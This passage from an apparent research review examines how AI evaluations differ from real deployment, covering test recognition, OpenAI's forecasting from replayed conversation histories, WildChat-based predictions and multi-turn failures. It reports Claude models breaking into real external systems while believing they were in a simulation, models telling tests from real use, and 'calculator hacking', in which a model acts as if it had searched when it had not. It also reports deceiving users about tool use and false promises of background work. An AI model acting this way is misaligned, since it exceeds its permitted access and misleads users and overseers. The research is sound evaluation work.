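Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Citing incidents of this kind, Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low.

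Turn structure may help models recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* includes a question about whether the conversation seems to have developed naturally, and lists informal tone and reactive follow-ups as signs that it has. A single complete prompt has no follow-ups, so a change in behaviour between one prompt and a conversation could partly depend on whether the model classifies the exchange as a test.

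### Tests built from real conversation histories

Testing a new model on real conversations can reduce most of these differences at once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. They take conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers use the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts and compare them with the real rates after release. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started using the method before releases.

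These tests are hard for models to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. For ordinary benchmarks and safety tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model's reasoning often mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

The method usually predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among comparable categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

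#### Where the forecasts went wrong

Because the researchers could repeat the test with different histories, they could separate two sources of error. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of a misbehaviour when model $X$ replies to histories from the use of model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the real rate for $X$ after release. For GPT-5.4, with histories from GPT-5.2, the ratio between the forecast and the real rate is

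$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor shows the effect of using older histories, in which users may have asked for different things and an older model wrote the replies. The second shows the effect of differences between the test environment and the real product, including its tools.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind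 the real product, which they have since corrected.

Tools remain a separate difficulty, because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation. OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools, then asked another model to pick the real continuation from a pair. When the imitating model had only basic information, the other model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could use the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

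In preliminary experiments, simulating several new turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The histories already contain the earlier turns, so this result does not show that conversation is unimportant. It suggests that a fixed history from a similar model can be good enough for estimating how common a misbehaviour is, even though the new model might have led the conversation elsewhere. The result may not extend to accuracy on tasks where users reveal details gradually, or to histories from a very different model.

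#### Older public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Two to three years of change in users, requests and models therefore made the forecasts worse, but they were still useful.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat poorly predicts the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks, such as promising to work in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or long tasks.

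They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order was almost the same as in an audit with Petri, a tool that generates multi-turn conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The rank correlation was 0.97, although about 67% of the WildChat conversations had two user messages or fewer.

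The match suggests that long, artificial conversations and short, real ones can lead to the same choice of model. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour that Petri tests for. If so, a model could rank well on both and still fail badly in a long conversation.

### Failures in conversations of four or more turns

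Scores and rankings do not show how often users meet failures that depend on earlier turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* estimated this from real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. It first identified six recurring problems in failed conversations, such as forgetting a detail mentioned in passing, and based its six kinds of task on them. It then sampled 2,000 other conversations to see how many failures these six problems covered.

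After removing duplicates and unreadable records, they had 1,875 conversations that a language model could label. The model labelled 1,354 of them (72.2%) as having a substantive problem. In 643 of those (47.5%), the most serious problem was one of the six, most often a failure to follow requirements that had built up over the conversation. The other 711 had problems such as made-up facts, tool errors, cut-off replies, lack of expertise and unsuitable refusals.

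An earlier filter had selected conversations that seemed likely to contain a problem, so these figures do not mean that the chatbot fails in 72% of all conversations. The filter may have found some kinds of failure more easily than others, which would also affect the 47.5%.

The sample also includes only conversations with at least four user messages, which leaves out most short chats. In the WildChat sample used by Sheahan and Carroll, at most a third of conversations had three or more user messages, so fewer had at least four. As a rough estimate, if conversations of every length were equally likely to contain a problem, and shorter ones never had any of the six problems, the six would be the main problem in less than 16% of all problem conversations ($0.33\times0.475$). The true share could be higher, since longer conversations have more replies that can go wrong and a model can misread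 a reference as early as the second turn. It could also be lower, because some of the six problems don't require several turns. For example, a single long prompt can contain dozens of requirements.

### Whether turn structure should come first

The case for ranking turn structure as the most important difference is strongest if we judge importance by the loss in scores or the severity of harm. In matched comparisons, models scored 39% lower on average over several turns than in one, and newer models still scored 33% lower. Few other differences have such a large measured effect on the same tasks and models. Between 40% and 83% of replies in the collected logs follow an earlier turn, so the problem could affect many replies. Single-turn tests may also almost entirely miss some serious failures, such as those of the models that endorsed stereotypes only after repeated pressure. The harm can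 be severe, as in the case of Allan Brooks, although the length of his conversation may not have caused it.

The case against giving turn structure the most weight relies more on how often it matters in use and whether it changes which model to choose. Many later turns are separate questions, on which models lose little performance, so the average loss over all conversations may be only about 13%. The ranking of models also changed little in the sharding experiment. Someone who only wants a good general model can therefore largely rely on single-turn scores, though less so when choosing between close competitors or for a particular task. In the document search experiment, having the search tool mattered more than receiving the whole question in one message. The largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts came from the test environment rather than the conversation histories.

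Neither case shows which difference tests should reproduce first for every purpose. A company that runs a document search service has good reason to reproduce its tools first, while one that offers emotional support has good reason to start with long conversations.

A third view is that the differences interact too much for any ranking to make sense. Suppose a model scores 90 on a benchmark, 80 with users who write in a dialect, 70 in conversation, and 40 when both apply. A developer who first removes the effect of conversation gains 40 points, then 10 from handling the dialect, and would conclude that conversation matters more. A developer who starts with the dialect gains 30 points, then 20 from conversation, and would conclude that dialect matters more.

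The few available measurements show smaller interactions than this. In the document search experiment, search helped almost as much in conversation as with the full question, so the effects of search and conversation were nearly additive. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested six models on conversations in which the user's earlier messages and latest message were each either speech or a transcript. For five models, the data were compatible with no interaction between the format of the earlier messages and that of the latest one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated interaction was only 2.1 points, although its size is uncertain.

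Interactions may be larger when they involve the user's own behaviour, which neither experiment tested. People who know little about a subject may leave out more details, spread them over more messages and fail to notice a wrong answer. Researchers could test this by giving experienced and inexperienced people the same tasks, with some of each group starting from a complete prompt and the others writing their own messages. If writing their own messages reduced performance much more for inexperienced people, a single figure for the effect of conversation would be misleading for both groups.
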